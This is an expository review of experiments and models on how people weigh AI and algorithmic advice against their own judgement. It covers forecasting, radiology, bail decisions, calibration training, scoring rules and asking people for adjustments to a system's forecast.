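In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, expected demand for a product is 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B, where A and B are two facts about the product. The system is given only A, so B is the person's private information. Take two products that both have A = 50. The system forecasts 131 + 1.6 × 50 = 211 for each. One has B = 100, which adds 75 to expected demand, and the other has B = 4, which adds only 3. Suppose a person guesses 250 for both and averages that guess with the system's forecast.

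| | B = 100 | B = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Person's first guess | 250 | 250 |
| Average of the two | 230.5 | 230.5 |
| Expected demand | 286 | 214 |
| Error from following the system | 75 | 3 |
| Error from averaging | 55.5 | 16.5 |

The person changes the system's forecast by 19.5 units for both products. If loss is measured by forecast error, the override reduces the loss by 19.5 for the product with B = 100 and increases it by 13.5 for the product with B = 4.

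When B is 4, the person follows the system too little. A weight of 92% on its forecast would have given the best answer, 214. When B is 100, they follow it too much. The best answer is then 286, which lies outside the range between the system's forecast of 211 and their own guess of 250, so any positive weight on the forecast moves them further from it. Ignoring the system completely would still leave them 36 too low. To reach 286, they would have to give the forecast a weight of −92%, which means moving away from it.

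The weight is negative because the system has already accounted for A correctly, and B calls for another 75 units on top of its forecast. The right calculation starts from that forecast and adds the effect of information the system lacks. People who treat the forecast as a rival opinion tend to compromise between it and their own estimate instead.

This example is rather extreme because the person's first guess ignored B. But averaging does damage even when the first guess uses private information perfectly. Someone who correctly worked out 286 and 214 and then averaged with the system would end up at 248.5 and 212.5, losing half of their useful adjustment in each case. The loss would be 37.5 units for the product where B matters and only 1.5 for the one where it hardly does.

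### Testing the habit

The first experiment tested whether people behave this way. Its 359 participants, recruited online, each forecast demand for 20 products with the system's forecasts in front of them. Depending on the condition, participants saw only products for which their private information was valuable, only products for which it wasn't, or a mixture.

A constant weight does little harm if every product is of the same kind, because one weight can suit them all. It should do much more harm when kinds are mixed, and mixing them did raise prediction error by 20% to 61%. General distrust of the system can't easily explain this, since distrustful people would have made the same mistakes on each kind of product separately.

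A mixture is also harder to learn from, which might raise errors for other reasons. But naive advice weighting predicts the direction of the mistakes as well as their size. People should stay too close to the system when they have valuable private information and stray too far from it when they don't, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found this pattern. (Two later experiments used the same task to test remedies.)

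Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, report that participants did adjust how they weighted the two forecasts according to how informative they were, but only slightly. People who already make small adjustments may need only a clearer signal of when to make them.

### Halfway to the recommendation

In their own experiment, Choi and colleagues asked 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw a portfolio that an AI model had built from the same table of returns and risks, and could revise their own. Some saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and others a more cautious one from GPT-4o, both leading models in spring 2024, when the experiment took place. A small bonus depended on each participant's simulated retirement wealth.

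About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. On average they moved about halfway (a mean weight on advice of 0.51).

After finishing, participants compared their original portfolio with the recommended one. About 27% believed that theirs had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. The researchers calculated that this was true of 3%. Their calculation treats the products' returns as unrelated, but assuming a moderate correlation raises the figure only to 6%.

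The people who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way from their first portfolio to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as the others did, but less of the change was toward the advice. This association remained after the researchers controlled for financial literacy and how well people understood the task.

Participants said they believed their own portfolio was better only after they had made their decision, so their answers don't show that overconfidence made them ignore the advice. Some may have kept their own portfolio for another reason and then convinced themselves it was better.

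Keeping one's own portfolio was not necessarily a mistake either, because how much risk to take is partly a matter of taste, and savers know their own taste best. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of efficiency, is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, per unit of risk. By that measure, 59% of participants started with a worse portfolio than the one the AI recommended, and the other 41% had no such reason to switch. The clear error was in what people believed about the portfolios, since about a quarter got the comparison wrong in their own favour even though the table in front of them contained everything they needed to make it.

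Each participant made only one revision, so an average weight of about one half doesn't show that anyone uses the same weight from case to case. Among those who revised, people whose portfolios were less efficient than the recommended one gave the recommendation 0.13 more weight. This suggests some sensitivity to the quality of the advice, but across all participants, people with less efficient portfolios did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation.

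### Moving furthest when surest

The rule a person follows is easier to see across many of their decisions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after the advice.

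People hardly changed their judgments when the AI confirmed something they were already sure of. They changed them more when it contradicted them, and most when they had been most confident of the opposite.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It implies that the right response to advice of fixed reliability depends on the probability a person starts with. Suppose the AI is four times as likely to output "over 21" for someone who is over 21 as for someone who isn't. A person who starts at 50% should move up 30 points to 80%. A person who starts at 5% should move up only 12 points, to about 17%, because they already had strong evidence against the "over 21" answer.

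Two simple rules predicted participants' answers better than a more complex model based on a distorted version of Bayes' rule. Under the first, the contraction rule, people take a weighted average, moving a fixed share of the way from their own belief towards a typical belief that agrees with the recommendation. If that typical belief is 70% and the share is one fifth, someone at 5% rises by 13 points to 18%, while someone at 50% rises by only 4 points. Under the second rule, people who already agree with the AI keep their belief, and everyone else moves part of the way towards the nearest belief that agrees with it.

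Under either rule, the people with the strongest evidence of their own move furthest from their initial view. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good their evidence is. If people who say 5% are wrong much more than 5% of the time, a large move may be justified. The photographs also gave people no information that the AI lacked, so this experiment shows how people combine beliefs but doesn't measure how much the habit harms their judgments when they have private information.

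The same patterns appeared whether or not participants had information about the AI's reliability. Half of them had none, so they had good reason not to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The other half received the AI's overall accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21.

### Overconfidence, distrust and double counting

People often give a good system too little weight. They may think too highly of their own judgement or too poorly of the system's, and these explanations are hard to separate because both lead to the same behaviour. In the earlier example of the ordinary products, the person is typically off by 20 units, the system by 10, and the right weight on the system is 0.8. A person will choose a weight of 0.5 if they believe their own typical error is also 10, or if they know it is 20 but believe the system's is 20 too.

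People may under-use an AI system because they overrate themselves or because they underrate the system. Only measuring the two beliefs separately can show which is responsible. The difference matters because evidence of the system's accuracy won't help someone who already accepts that it is accurate. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people under-used AI more because they were overconfident in themselves than because they doubted the AI.

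People can also misunderstand how their own information relates to the system's. The best evidence for this comes from a radiology experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and stated the probability of various conditions. They had either the image alone or the image with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (which the AI didn't use), or both. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored the answers against the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists, so "accurate" here means close to expert opinion.

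The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did, which shows that the radiologists had useful information the AI lacked. Their stated probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate.

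Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI too little weight "automation neglect". It could come from overconfidence or distrust, and by itself it can't explain the harm. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of disease at 30% without the AI, and the correct figure given both the radiologist's information and the AI's is 70%. A radiologist who underweights the AI settles on a figure in between, such as 45% or 55%. If they treat patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, at worst they make the same decision as they would have made alone. When the radiologist's initial figure and the correct one are on the same side of the threshold, so is every figure between them, and the decision doesn't change. Underweighting the AI wastes some of its value, but on average it leaves nobody worse off than having no AI.

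To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues propose a second error, which they call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen themselves, even though both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a shadow on the image multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9. A radiologist who sees the shadow correctly puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 40%. It adds no new evidence, so the right answer is still 40%. If the radiologist treats the prediction as new evidence, they multiply the odds by six again and reach 80%.

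The radiologist can do this even while giving the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve. If they multiply the odds by only the square root of six, they still reach 62%, which is too far towards disease and crosses the 50% threshold.

The best-fitting model that Agarwal and colleagues tried includes both errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by theory alone, showing that an informative AI can make decisions worse if people treat overlapping information as independent.

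The finding that accuracy didn't improve is more certain than the estimates of how much each error contributes. Those estimates come from a version of Bayes' rule much like the one that fitted poorly in the experiment with the faces. Kovach and colleagues studied lay people who received a bare recommendation, whereas the radiologists were experts who saw probabilities, so a different model may well suit them. Still, the conclusion that the radiologists underweight the AI depends partly on the model, unlike the finding that the AI made them less accurate in some kinds of case.

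These errors would call for different kinds of help. Overconfident people need better evidence about their own accuracy, but in most jobs they rarely learn how their overrides turned out. People who double-count need to know what the system has already taken into account. But neither overconfidence nor distrust fully explains naive advice weighting. An overconfident planner could still rely more on the system when they know nothing special about a product and less when they do. Correcting the overconfidence would make them give the system more weight in every case, including cases where they should give it little.

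### Overriding for other reasons

Some bad overrides involve no misjudgement, because people also accept or reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, such as how they will look to others. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 Americans sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone knew that they would learn in a short video call at the end whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of them also knew that the caller would discuss how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

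Expecting this review made people switch 4.5 fewer times per hundred photographs and get 2.7 fewer right. If the missing switches caused the whole loss in accuracy, most of them were worth making, but nervousness could also have made people's first answers worse. The caller was a stranger who had no power over their pay. Participants expecting a review were 55% more likely to say that the call made them uncomfortable, and they were less satisfied with how well they had used the AI. The effects were larger for participants from minorities than for white participants.

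The treatment did not change what people knew about the photographs or the AI, so an aid that improved their estimate of when the AI was right might have helped them little. Image concerns could be stronger at work, where the observers are colleagues and managers, but they might not always push people towards overriding. For example, someone who rarely follows the system may worry about seeming old-fashioned.

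Fear of blame pushes people to follow an algorithm's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against that advice. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain may face an audit or a public outcry if that person commits a crime. If the algorithm had recommended release, the judge would have some protection from blame. A mistaken override can also simply feel worse to someone who sees the recommendation as the default.

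Suppose that jailing someone who would not offend is a loss of 1 to society, and releasing someone who then offends is a loss of 3. Releasing a defendant is better for society if the chance of an offence is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose the judge personally loses a further 2 if they release someone against the algorithm's advice and that person offends. When the algorithm recommends detention, the judge's own threshold for release falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%.

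Suppose the algorithm would detain a defendant, and the judge correctly estimates that the defendant has a 20% chance of offending. Society's expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from release and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from jail, so the override is worth 0.2 to society. The judge's expected loss is also 0.8 from jail, but it is 0.2 × 5 = 1 from release, so the same override is worth −0.2 to the judge. The judge therefore follows the algorithm, and society loses the benefit of the judge's knowledge.

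The distortion can also work in the other direction. If judges suffer an extra loss of 1 when they needlessly jail someone against a recommendation to release, they will follow that recommendation until the chance of an offence reaches 2/5, or 40%. They therefore follow the algorithm too often whether it recommends jail or release.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the designer should less often give the recommendation that judges are penalized for defying, and should sometimes give no recommendation. When the algorithm is nearly undecided, its recommendation contains little information but exposes the judge to the full extra penalty for defying it. Withholding the recommendation then loses little information and leaves the judge free to use what they know. This result is theoretical and depends on people really having such preferences. Almog cites work by Albright suggesting that recommendations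 do give judges reputational cover when they make visible mistakes.

Asking people for a probability as well as a decision can help separate misjudgement from these other motives. A judge who puts the risk at 20% and still detains the defendant may need protection from blame more than a better estimate. In some cases, the radiologists' stated probabilities were less accurate when they could see the AI's, so their errors came at least partly from their beliefs. The bail judges' greater compliance before elections seems to come from another motive, because an upcoming vote gives a judge no new information about the defendants.

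## Asking people how sure they are of their own judgement

To decide whether to override a system, people need some idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. Suppose someone judges from a photograph that a person is over 21, and an AI system that is right 80% of the time disagrees. Suppose also that half the people in such photographs are over 21, and that the judge's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the judge is 70% sure, the odds of being right are 7 to 3 before the advice. The AI's disagreement divides those odds by four, which leaves 7 to 12, or a 37% chance, so the judge should follow the AI. A judge who is 90% sure ends up at 69% and should override. Under these assumptions, the better choice is whichever judgement is more likely to be right on its own.

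Someone who is right in only 70% of such cases but feels 90% sure will therefore override the AI when they should follow it. Researchers have tried teaching people how accurate they are, and making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. To study either method, researchers need people to state their confidence honestly.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Experimenters usually pay people according to how accurate their stated probabilities turn out to be, but a payment proportional to the probability given to the correct answer encourages people to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a participant states a probability r that the person is over 21, and earns r dollars if that is true and 1 − r dollars if not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest when r is 1, so they should claim to be certain.

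A proper scoring rule pays people so that they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a judge reports a probability r that a person is over 21, the quadratic rule pays the judge 1 − (1 − r)² if the person is over 21 and 1 − r² if not.

| Stated probability | Payment if over 21 | Payment if under 21 | Average for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
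| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

If someone is 70% sure that a person is over 21 but reports 90%, they earn 8 cents more if the person is over 21 and 32 cents less if not, so they should expect to lose 4 cents on average by exaggerating.

Under this rule, a cautious participant may still report 50%, which pays 75 cents for certain, rather than take a gamble worth slightly more on average. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui solved this problem with the binarized scoring rule, which rewards reports with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A report of 70% then gives a 91% chance of the prize if the person is over 21 and a 51% chance if not. Because there are only two outcomes, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

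Few participants would work this out for themselves, and Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that explaining the rule in detail can make reports less truthful. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, therefore told participants little beyond the fact that honest answers gave them the best chance of a $5 bonus. The method works partly because participants believe this.

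### Ability and calibration

Caplin and colleagues use these probabilities to separate how much people know from how well they know what they know. Let B be the stated probability that the person in a photograph is over 21, and let S be 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. The answer counts as right (R = 1) if B is on the correct side of 50%, wrong (R = 0) if it is on the other side, and half right (R = 0.5) if it is exactly 50%. Ability is average accuracy:

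A = E[R].

Confidence, K, is the larger of B and 1 − B, so a report of 20% counts as 80% confidence that the person is under 21. Calibration is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

C = −|E[K] − E[R]|.

A perfect score is zero. Someone who is 85% confident on average and right 70% of the time scores −0.15. Someone who is 60% confident on average and right 75% of the time gets the same score, though the first person is overconfident and the second is underconfident.

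Good calibration in this sense doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A person who says 70% for every photograph, and is right about 70% of them, has a perfect calibration score, but their reports don't show which photographs they have misjudged. They can infer from their confidence that they should never override the AI that is right 80% of the time. To pick out cases where overriding would help, they would have to be more confident on the photographs they get right than on those they get wrong.

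### Who gained from AI help

In the experiment, 732 people recruited online judged 160 photographs in eight blocks of 20. The people pictured were aged 16 to 19 or 23 to 26. The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI system's probability alongside each photograph in four of the blocks. Those participants judged the other four blocks alone, and the remaining 239 people judged all eight alone. This let the researchers measure ability and calibration on different photographs from the ones they used to measure the benefit of AI.

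The AI outperformed about 94% of the people working alone. Participants knew that it was better than the average person and worse than the best. Even so, about 80% were overconfident in their own judgement, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5% to about 72.4%. Among people of equal ability, those with a calibration score one standard deviation higher gained about 1.4 points more, or 20% of the average benefit. Less able people also gained more, since they had more to learn from the AI. By this estimate, someone one standard deviation below average in ability and one above in calibration gained nearly 10 points, while someone with the opposite profile gained less than 3.

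Overconfident people did worse mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did worse mainly on those where it was wrong. This would happen if confidence simply determined how often people deferred to the AI. Of those who had help, 68% would have done better by copying the AI every time, so most needed to defer more. The results are therefore consistent with calibrated people following the AI at a better rate, but they don't show that these people know which of its answers to reject. Participants saw each photograph together with the AI's probability, so we don't know how they would have judged the same photograph without it.

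### The same pattern among radiologists

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who also worked on the photograph experiment, looked for this pattern among the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described in the previous section. An unusually bad reading without AI would make a radiologist look less able and the AI look more helpful, so Martin measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on all their cases except the one in question.

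Average accuracy was only slightly higher with AI (90.6%) than without it (90.1%). Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a calibration score one standard deviation higher tended to improve by 0.493 percentage points more with AI (p = 0.026), which is almost as much as the average improvement.

This result is fragile. Martin reports 16 versions of the analysis. The association has the same direction in all of them, but it is not significant at the 5% level in nine. The table gives those nine, along with the main analysis and the version with the largest estimate.

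| Version of the analysis | Points of improvement per standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.493 | 0.026 |
| Third experimental design only (35 radiologists) | 0.812 | 0.009 |
| First design only (159 radiologists) | 0.481 | 0.174 |
| Second design only (33 radiologists) | 0.153 | 0.302 |
| First and second designs | 0.393 | 0.132 |
| A subsample of 140 radiologists | 0.337 | 0.246 |
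| Every radiologist counts equally | 0.501 | 0.054 |
| Cases without clinical history | 0.636 | 0.063 |
| Cases with clinical history | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Calibration within ten bands of confidence | 0.363 | 0.238 |
| Overconfidence in place of calibration | −0.343 | 0.121 |

Some of these versions probably fail only because they use less data. The estimate for the first design, for instance, is almost the same as the main one. The third design and the version with ten bands are more concerning. In the third design, radiologists saw the AI's predictions when they read the same X-rays a second time, so their improvement may come partly from the second look. The version with ten bands compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, not just on average, which is closer to what a radiologist needs when deciding about one patient. The association is weaker in this version.

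Both studies compare people whose calibration already differed, and neither changed anyone's calibration. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful or pay more attention to the AI, which could explain the results. General intelligence is a less likely explanation, because accounting for scores on a reasoning test hardly changed the result in the photograph experiment. Caplin and colleagues also simulated a world in which everyone is perfectly calibrated. AI help narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.84 points to 3.86, and in the simulation the gap fell to 2.30. The last figure assumes that people who became calibrated would benefit as much as people who already were, which neither study tested.

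### Training people to know their own accuracy

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to change people's calibration. Their participants used facts such as age, education and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In a first experiment with 94 people, those with worse calibration made more mistakes both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

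A second experiment, with 241 people and no AI, compared three kinds of training with no training. One group had to say which facts favoured the opposite answer and why they might be mistaken. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third did 20 practice cases, learned after each whether they had been right and over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. All three groups became more accurate than the untrained group, but calibration improved only in the groups that considered the opposite answer or got feedback.

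Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets were too small to matter, since 200 coins were worth a dollar. The payoff was also badly designed for the purpose. A bet of b coins on an answer with probability p of being right gains b(2p − 1) coins on average, so anyone more than 50% sure should bet all ten. Like the payment that rewards claiming certainty, it gives people no reason to distinguish 55% confidence from 95%.

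People were poor judges of whether the training had worked. The untrained group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more accurate than people in the feedback group or the consider-the-opposite group rated theirs.

In the third experiment, 57 people received the feedback training, then they and 60 untrained people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. The trained group made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, but this may not mean fewer detrimental overrides, because their first answers, before any advice, were also better. This was perhaps because they had just practised on cases with the correct answers provided. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about as often as untrained people did, and their final decisions in these cases were not significantly more accurate. The experiment therefore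 found no clear change in either discrimination or the rate of overriding.

Training did lead people to settle disagreements more often in favour of whichever party was more confident, in line with the rule at the start of this section. This reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or hesitant and wrong, but increased them when its confidence was misleading.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial that showed people their mistakes. The 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. Between the sets, about half did four practice questions with feedback that gave the correct answers and explained any mistakes. The others did the same questions without feedback.

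Among people who had overestimated their first score, the tutorial seemed to help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. They switched to correct advice in 36% of the cases where they had been wrong, up from 24%, and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 52% of the time, up from 29%. Neither change met the study's strict threshold for significance. Among people who had underestimated themselves, the rate of switching to correct advice fell from 68% to 45%, and the rate of keeping a correct answer fell from 72% to 30%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made these people overrate themselves, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing its mistakes.

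Luck could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone usually gets four of six questions right and always estimates their score as four. If they get only two right in the first set, they count as an overestimator, and they will probably do better next time without any tutorial. If they get all six right, they count as an underestimator and will probably do worse next time. Luck could also explain why the average error in people's estimates of their scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, because this comparison left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

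Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who did not avoids this problem, because the tutorial was assigned at random. On the second set of questions, the tutorial had no effect on accuracy or reliance that met the study's threshold. He and colleagues think opposite effects on the two groups cancelled each other out. To test this, they would need to compare each group with people who had misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial.

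### Answering before seeing the advice

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice can also prompt them to use their own judgement. *To Trust or to Think* tested this in its nutrition experiment. It also tested making people wait 30 seconds for the advice and making them press a button to see it. The paper calls these three ways of making people think "cognitive forcing" and compares them, as a group, with showing the advice and an explanation immediately.

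When the AI named the wrong source of carbohydrate in a meal, people followed it 64% of the time with immediate advice and 48% with forcing. Yet overall accuracy on this part of the task hardly differed, at 56% and 57%. People in the forcing group must therefore have rejected more good advice too. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so a rough calculation from the averages gives these rates of overriding:

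| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 36% | about 28% |
| Forcing | 52% | about 33% |

Overrides of wrong advice rose by more than overrides of right advice, which suggests that people did get better at telling the two apart. Accuracy barely changed because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and because some people who rejected wrong advice chose another wrong answer. On the full task, which also required picking a replacement ingredient, forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

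The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the effect may have little to do with answering first. On the full task, the improvement when the AI was wrong was significant only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

A later experiment shows that people often abandon an answer they have already given. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer 46% of the time. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer 42% of the time. By this measure, they were no better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice. Everyone answered alone first, though, and they might have done even worse without that step.

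Participants then saw one of six aids. Entering their own confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, but seeing it beside the AI's confidence did. With only 18 people per aid, that difference is weak evidence.

Confidence seems to influence whether people override an AI. Tejeda and colleagues, cited by Caplin and colleagues, inferred from an experiment with blurred photographs that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when they were unsure of their own answer and the AI was highly confident. An aid that only made people more confident would probably increase both good and bad overrides.

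People's confidence ratings may be a worse measure of how good their own judgement was if they give them after receiving advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that receiving advice made people more confident, and that confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy among those who had asked for the advice.

An employer could also pay people to think for themselves instead of forcing them to. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for independent decisions, because people may accept advice just to save effort. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 units to someone, and working it out takes effort worth 1 unit. The person would be right 80% of the time on their own, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Working it out brings 8 − 1 = 7 units on average and accepting the advice brings 7.5, so the person accepts it even though their own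 answer would be more likely to be right.

A bonus of 1 unit offsets the effort of independent work and makes it the better choice. Someone who is right only 70% of the time would still accept the advice, as they should. But a bonus of 2 units would lead that person to work alone too, and their decisions would be worse. The employer would have to match the bonus to effort it can't see, and workers would still need to know how accurate they are.

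### Do first answers anchor people?

Asking people for a first answer might make them stick to it. The best test would be to ask a random half of participants for a first answer and then give everyone the same advice. The nutrition experiment randomly assigned people to answer first or see the advice immediately, but its main comparison combines answering first with the other two forms of forcing. The 2026 belief-updating experiment with photographs of faces shows how people revise a belief they have stated, but it can't isolate this effect either, because everyone stated a belief first.

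Kovach and colleagues found that people left their stated probability unchanged 78.6% of the time, but much of this came when the recommendation agreed with what they already believed, which makes the figure weaker evidence of anchoring. Only 8.5% of participants never changed a belief. When the AI's recommendation was "over 21", people who had put the chance of that at 10% or less raised their estimate from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. People whose estimates had been only slightly on the other side of 50% from the AI's recommendation moved by about 8 points. If stating a belief simply committed people to it, those with the firmest beliefs should have moved least. Anchoring could still have made all of these moves smaller.

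The experiment used the same 160 photographs as Caplin and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. In the earlier experiment, where people gave no first answer, accuracy rose by 6.9 points with AI help. In the later one, it rose by 4.4 points, from 61.8% to 66.2%, although the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time. Anchoring on the first answer would produce a smaller gain. But the earlier participants saw the AI's probability, while the later ones saw only a recommendation and couldn't tell when the AI was nearly undecided. The samples also differed, so the comparison can't show that the first answer caused the smaller gain.

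If people don't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, they may anchor on the AI's instead. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews had the most influence on people who saw them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion. They were anchored by other people's opinions, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of stating one's own.

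Even if first answers anchor people somewhat, recording them shows changes of mind that a final decision hides. Someone who moves from 2.5% to 32% has revised their estimate a good deal but still answers "under 21". A record of final decisions would show only an override, the same as for someone who had ignored the AI.

Reports before and after advice can also show whether people respond differently when the AI is wrong. After a recommendation of "over 21", participants on average stopped moving towards the AI once their first belief was above about 62%. That point was the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong, and nearly so after "under 21". Beyond what they could infer from their first belief, participants seem to have had little sense of when the AI was wrong.

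However, a confidence report doesn't show where the confidence comes from. A merchant who is 90% sure that a car part will sell may have heard from a supplier about early demand, or may have looked at the same sales history as the system. Only the supplier's information is a reason to override the forecast, which already uses the sales history.

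## Asking for an adjustment instead of an answer

A merchant's own sales forecast mixes what a supplier said with the merchant's reading of the sales history, which the system already uses, probably better than the merchant does. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking only for what they call the private information adjustment, which is how much the system's forecast should change because of information that the person has and the system doesn't use.

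For the earlier product with A = 50 and B = 100, the system forecasts 211, the person guessed 250 and expected demand is 286. If they think only about B and name an adjustment of +60, the forecast becomes 271. That is 15 units too low, compared with 36 for their own guess and 55.5 for averaging the two forecasts. They underestimated the effect of B, which is 75, but they didn't have to estimate anything else. For the product with B = 4, the right adjustment is +3. Someone who answers +10 is off by 7 units, compared with 16.5 for averaging.

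### Why an adjustment contains less error

To make a full forecast, people must work out what the public information (the facts the system also has) implies and what their private information adds. They make random errors in both steps, so the same person might give a different number for the same facts on another day. When people give only an adjustment to the system's forecast, the system handles the public information, so the adjustment contains only their error in judging the private information.

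A simple model shows how much this matters. Let demand be P + V, where P is the part that the system correctly predicts from public information and V is the effect of private information, which is zero on average. Let u and v be the person's random errors in handling the two. The full forecast is

P + V + u + v,

and the adjustment is V + v. The system knows P, so it can subtract P from the full forecast, but this still leaves V + u + v. If the errors are unrelated, the estimate of V then has an error variance of σ²(u) + σ²(v), compared with σ²(v) for the adjustment.

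Ibrahim and colleagues assume that the person's answer becomes an input to the algorithm, which can learn from past cases how much weight to give it. If N is the error variance of the estimate of V, the best weight is σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + N), and the average squared error that remains is

σ²(V) × N / (σ²(V) + N).

Suppose private information typically changes demand by 20 units, so the system's forecast is typically off by 20 units without the person's help. The table shows the final forecast's typical error when the algorithm uses the best weight.

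| Person's error with public information | Person's error with private information | Final error using the full forecast | Final error using the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 18.3 | 17.9 |

These numbers follow the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues proved for their own models. Asking for an adjustment helps more when people make larger random errors with public information, and less when they make larger errors with private information. In the latter case, the algorithm gives their answer little weight whether it is a forecast or an adjustment. In the second row, the person's full forecast is typically off by 22 units, which is worse than the system alone, but the algorithm can still use it to reduce the error from 20 to 14.9.

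The advantage disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters, even if they are consistently wrong. Suppose someone always adds 2 units of demand for each unit of A, when the right figure is 1.6. The algorithm has A too, so it can learn this habit and remove the excess, leaving the effect of B. It can't remove a mistake that changes from day to day.

An algorithm could undo naive advice weighting. If a person always works out the right answer and then moves halfway to the system's forecast, the algorithm can recover the right answer by doubling the distance between the forecast and the answer the person reports. But when the person has the last word, as people usually do when they override a system, nobody makes this correction. Asking for an adjustment might then help for a different reason, by discouraging people from averaging their answer with the system's.

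### Testing the question

Ibrahim and colleagues ran controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The results supported their predictions, including those about when the advantage of asking for adjustments grows and shrinks. This is good evidence that adjustments give an algorithm more useful information than answers do. It is weaker evidence about whether people can pick the right recommendations to override, because here the algorithm determines how much weight their adjustments get.

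In their third demand experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to steer people from averaging to using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the system's forecast. Prediction error fell by 34%. In the previous experiment, telling people which inputs the system used had cut error by 25%. Because these results come from separate experiments, the difference between them is only a rough guide to which aid works better.

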